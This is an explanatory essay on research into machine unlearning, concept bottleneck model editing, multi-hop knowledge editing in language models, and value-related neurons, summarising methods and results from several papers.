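*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author was Cheng-Long Wang, proposed a way to measure what remains after unlearning. Each record gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the model still fits the record as closely as the original model did and 0 means it responds to the record as it would to one it was not trained on. A deleted record that scores above 0 is under-unlearned. A retained record that scores below 1 is over-unlearned, because the deletion has weakened the model's fit to a record it should not have affected. In the 2024 version of the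 paper, the aim was to monitor these scores throughout the unlearning process so that operators could correct failures.

Researchers usually check deletions with membership inference attacks, which predict whether a record was in the training data. These attacks are designed to give yes-or-no answers, and one of the strongest requires training up to 256 extra models, which takes far more computation than retraining. The new method, Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM), needs only one extra "shadow" model, trained in advance without the record.

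The tester gives the record to the shadow model, the original model and the unlearned model, and notes each model's confidence p in the correct label. The shadow model's confidence indicates how well a model can predict the label without training on the record. Many confidences are close to 1, so IAM spreads them out by converting each p to −log(−log p). A confidence of 0.99 becomes 4.6, and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

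IAM then places a series of levels between the shadow model's response and the original model's. For each level i, it estimates the probability qᵢ that the unlearned model's response is higher than a typical response at that level. The score is a weighted average:

score = Σ i·qᵢ / Σ i.

With four levels, a response that is clearly above the first two and clearly below the other two scores (1 + 2)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 0.3. The lowest level counts least because a model that had never seen the record would exceed it about half the time by chance.

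A single shadow model isn't enough to measure how much responses vary between models, so IAM uses the variation between records instead. Wang and colleagues proved that, with a slightly modified conversion, both kinds of variation have the same upper bound. They did not prove that the two are equal or that the scores are correct, so the evidence for IAM's accuracy is experimental.

In one test they retrained the model without 500 random images, so they knew which ones were gone. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, IAM ranked a retained image above a removed one about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the best rival and 50% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, IAM reached only 67%. The CIFAR-10 model classified 94% of new images correctly, compared with 72% for the CIFAR-100 model, so it treated seen and unseen images much more alike.

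Partial unlearning is harder to test because nobody knows the true scores. The team trained shadow models on the original model's data, saved 20 stages of each, and treated i/20 as the true score for stage i. IAM's rank correlation with these scores was 0.71 on CIFAR-100 and 0.48 on CIFAR-10, higher than any competing method's. However, this test assumes that a partly forgotten record looks like a partly learned one, which may not hold for every unlearning method.

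The team also used IAM to test how well seven approximate unlearning methods delete a whole class from CIFAR-100. After retraining, the deleted images scored 0.01 on average. Two methods matched that, but the other five left average scores between 0.32 and 0.59. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the deleted data, was the worst. On another image set, CINIC-10, only two methods left such high scores. The team set the thresholds for an acceptable score by experiment and left their theoretical basis to future work.

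### Erased or only suppressed

IAM uses only a model's outputs, but a model can stop giving an answer and still contain the knowledge behind it. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when developers fine-tune a language model (train it further) to make it forget a subject. Yihuai Hong led the work during an internship at the International Digital Economy Academy in China. Hu and Di Wang were co-authors.

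Each layer of a language model contains attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which researchers believe stores most of the model's facts. The MLP's output is a sum of value vectors, which hold the knowledge, each weighted by a coefficient that depends on the input. Fine-tuning could therefore stop a model from answering questions about a subject by changing the value vectors, the coefficients or the attention.

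To find out which, the team fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to forget ten well-known concepts each. They then restored parts of the original model, usually five layers at a time, and checked whether the original predictions returned. A recovery score of 1 means they returned fully.

Restoring the value vectors recovered almost nothing, with scores below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave a peak above 0.9. The model still had its fine-tuned value vectors in those runs, so fine-tuning must have suppressed the knowledge in them without erasing it.

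Suppression also affected other subjects. In tests of four unlearning methods, the more a model's answers about the target changed, the more its answers to unrelated questions changed. The team measured this by word overlap with the model's earlier answers, so harmless rewording also counts as damage. They acknowledge ignoring small changes in other parts of the models, which might still matter. All these results come from two models of about seven billion parameters.

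Later work outside the lab supports their conclusion. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable by prompts that emphasise certain keywords or to make the model's general performance collapse.

IAM can detect a crude form of suppression. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on BBC news articles, then instructed the model to respond as if it didn't know some of them. Those articles had an IAM score of 0.90, slightly higher than the retained ones, compared with 0.33 for a model retrained without them. The instruction changed no parameters, and the model's confidence in the text stayed high. But fine-tuning that lowers the model's confidence and leaves the value vectors intact could produce a low score. IAM can reveal that unlearning has failed, but a low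 score does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

Di Wang also co-authored a 2026 paper, with Zhaoyang Chu as first author, on removing sensitive data that code-writing models have memorised.

### Editing without retraining

A hospital may also need to correct what its model learned from a scan, or drop a medical concept that proves irrelevant. A concept bottleneck model makes such changes easier to specify. For example, a model for knee X-rays first predicts concepts such as joint space narrowing, then uses only those predictions to grade the disease. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren et al., 2024) presents a way to correct concept labels, or remove concepts or whole records, without retraining. Lijie Hu, then Wang's doctoral student, led the work with Chenyang Ren and Zhengyu Hu, and it appeared at ICML in 2025.

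Their method uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would change if one record were missing. At the end of training, the gradients of all the records cancel out. Removing record z upsets this balance, and the influence function estimates the parameters θ′ that would restore it:

θ′ ≈ θ + H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here θ is the current set of parameters, ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the record's loss, and H, the Hessian, describes how the total loss curves. An average is the simplest example. If 100 numbers average 50 and one of them is 149, removing it lowers the average to exactly 49. The influence function gives 49.01. The error is small because one number has little effect on the average of a hundred.

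A concept bottleneck model needs this correction twice, because its second part, which makes the final decision, takes the first part's concept predictions as input. The method edits the concept predictor, then uses the edited predictions to adjust the second part. Removing a concept also causes a problem because the new model has fewer parameters than the old one. Hu and colleagues keep the concept's place but fix its value at zero, make the edit, and then delete the empty place. They proved that this substitution doesn't change the final decision when the second part is linear, as it usually is.

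The edit is only an approximation. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse, and the method replaces it with a matrix that is easier to invert. Hu and colleagues derive error bounds for the concept predictor and argue that the error is tolerable under certain conditions. However, Basu, Pope and Feizi, working outside the lab, reported in 2021 that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. Cheng-Long Wang and his co-authors also cite this result as a weakness of approximate unlearning.

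The experiments used knee X-rays, bird photographs and celebrity portraits. After the team deleted 3% of the 36,369 knee records, retraining the model took 319 minutes and gave an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.881, while editing it took 2.5 minutes and gave 0.880. In their preprint, the team put the editing time at roughly 22–30% of the retraining time, but their timings give about 1%.

Similar accuracy is weak evidence that the records no longer influence the model, because deleting a random 3% of the data may barely affect accuracy. The team's membership test is more informative. Before editing, 200 bird photographs from the training set had an average membership score of 0.0635, compared with 0.0495 for photographs not used in training. Editing lowered the average for the 200 to 0.0521, closing about four-fifths of the gap. An average can still obscure individual photographs that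 the model has strongly memorized, which is the problem IAM was designed to detect.

In *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Lin, Ren and colleagues, again including Hu and Di Wang, extended the method to cover adding new records. A hospital could use this to update a model as new cases arrive.

### Facts that need several steps

Editing a language model raises a similar problem, because an old fact can survive the edit. For example, a model edited to name Hartford instead of Madrid as the capital of Spain may answer Hartford when asked directly, but still answer Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship.

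Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. Zhuoran Zhang of Peking University led the study, and Hu and Di Wang were the corresponding authors. ICML accepted it for 2025. The team translated the internal state of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, after each layer into the words that were most likely at that point. In two-step questions, the unnamed subject, such as Spain, was most prominent in layers 15 to 17, and the answer in layers 21 to 24.

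The order alone doesn't show that the model uses the first step to find the answer, so the team suppressed the information about the unnamed subject. Doing this in the middle layers lowered the probability of the answer, while suppressing an unrelated word had little effect. Earlier research had found that models answer direct questions by retrieving facts from shallower MLP layers. Existing editing methods change only those layers, so the model can still retrieve the old fact from deeper layers when a question has several steps.

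Results from an existing method, PMET, fitted this explanation. The model answered 64% of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact was the first step, but only 3% when it was the second.

The team's own method, IFMET, edits each fact twice. It first uses a direct prompt to change layers 3 to 8. To change layers 16 to 20, it then builds a two-step prompt, such as one asking for the capital of the country where Barcelona is located. Each edit chooses weights that produce the new fact while changing the model's responses for other facts as little as possible. This calculation has an exact solution, but no theorem guarantees that the model will then reason correctly with the new fact.

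On 3,000 test cases with questions of two to four steps, IFMET raised accuracy from 17% to 31%. The model still gave the old answer in 21% of cases, down from 29%. Before any editing, it had answered 43% of the questions correctly with the original facts, so even a perfect edit might not bring accuracy close to 100%.

The two-step prompts came from the same collection of facts as the test questions, which may have helped IFMET. But in a smaller test where LLaMA-2 generated the prompts, IFMET's accuracy was 27%, compared with 28% with the prepared prompts and 16% for PMET.

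The deeper edits also disturbed more of the model's other knowledge. In a smaller test on GPT-J, 79% of related facts stayed unchanged with PMET, compared with 70% with IFMET. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Editing one fact took about ten seconds, twice as long as before.

### From faithful explanations to value neurons

The lab's work on explanation began with attention. Hu, Yixin Liu, Di Wang and others wrote a paper on how to more faithfully explain vision transformers, which are image models that use attention. ICML chose it as a spotlight paper in 2024.

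One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change the part of the model it identifies and see whether the output changes as expected. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Yi Su, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues did this for the values that language models express. Su and Zhang led the work, Shu Yang and Hu were the corresponding authors, and the paper appeared in the Findings of the 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing.

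The team used a psychological survey by Shalom Schwartz that groups human values into four dimensions: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement. They used GPT-4o to write 640 descriptions of people who hold a value or its opposite, and 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas. They then told a model to adopt a description and answer a question, and recorded which of its MLP neurons were active.

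For each neuron, δ is the share of prompts for a value that activated it minus the share of prompts for the opposite value that did. The team kept neurons whose δ was at least 3 percentage points in either direction. To strengthen a value, they multiplied the activity of its neurons by 1 + 2δ and suppressed the neurons associated with its opposite. A neuron active in 60% of prompts for openness and 50% of prompts for the opposite has δ = 0.1, so strengthening openness increases its activity by 20%.

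They tested four models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the value, from 1 to 5. For openness in Llama-3.1-8B, the edited model scored 4.68, compared with 4.42 for the best competing method of choosing neurons. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference. Fewer than 0.4% of the neurons in each layer met the threshold, and most of these were in the middle layers.

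The comparison with random neurons is good evidence that the chosen neurons affect what the models write. It is weaker evidence that these neurons encode a model's own values, because the prompts included instructions to forget its identity and adopt a given outlook. The neurons may control how well the model plays an assigned role.

Su and colleagues also acknowledge that Schwartz's dimensions overlap, since enjoying life belongs to both openness and self-enhancement, and that the main evaluation does not measure factual accuracy or reasoning. The choice of neurons also depends on how a value-related neuron is defined. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) compares each neuron's activity across twelve values and looks for neurons that respond mainly to one. A neuron that separates openness from its opposite could fail that test if it also responds to several other values.
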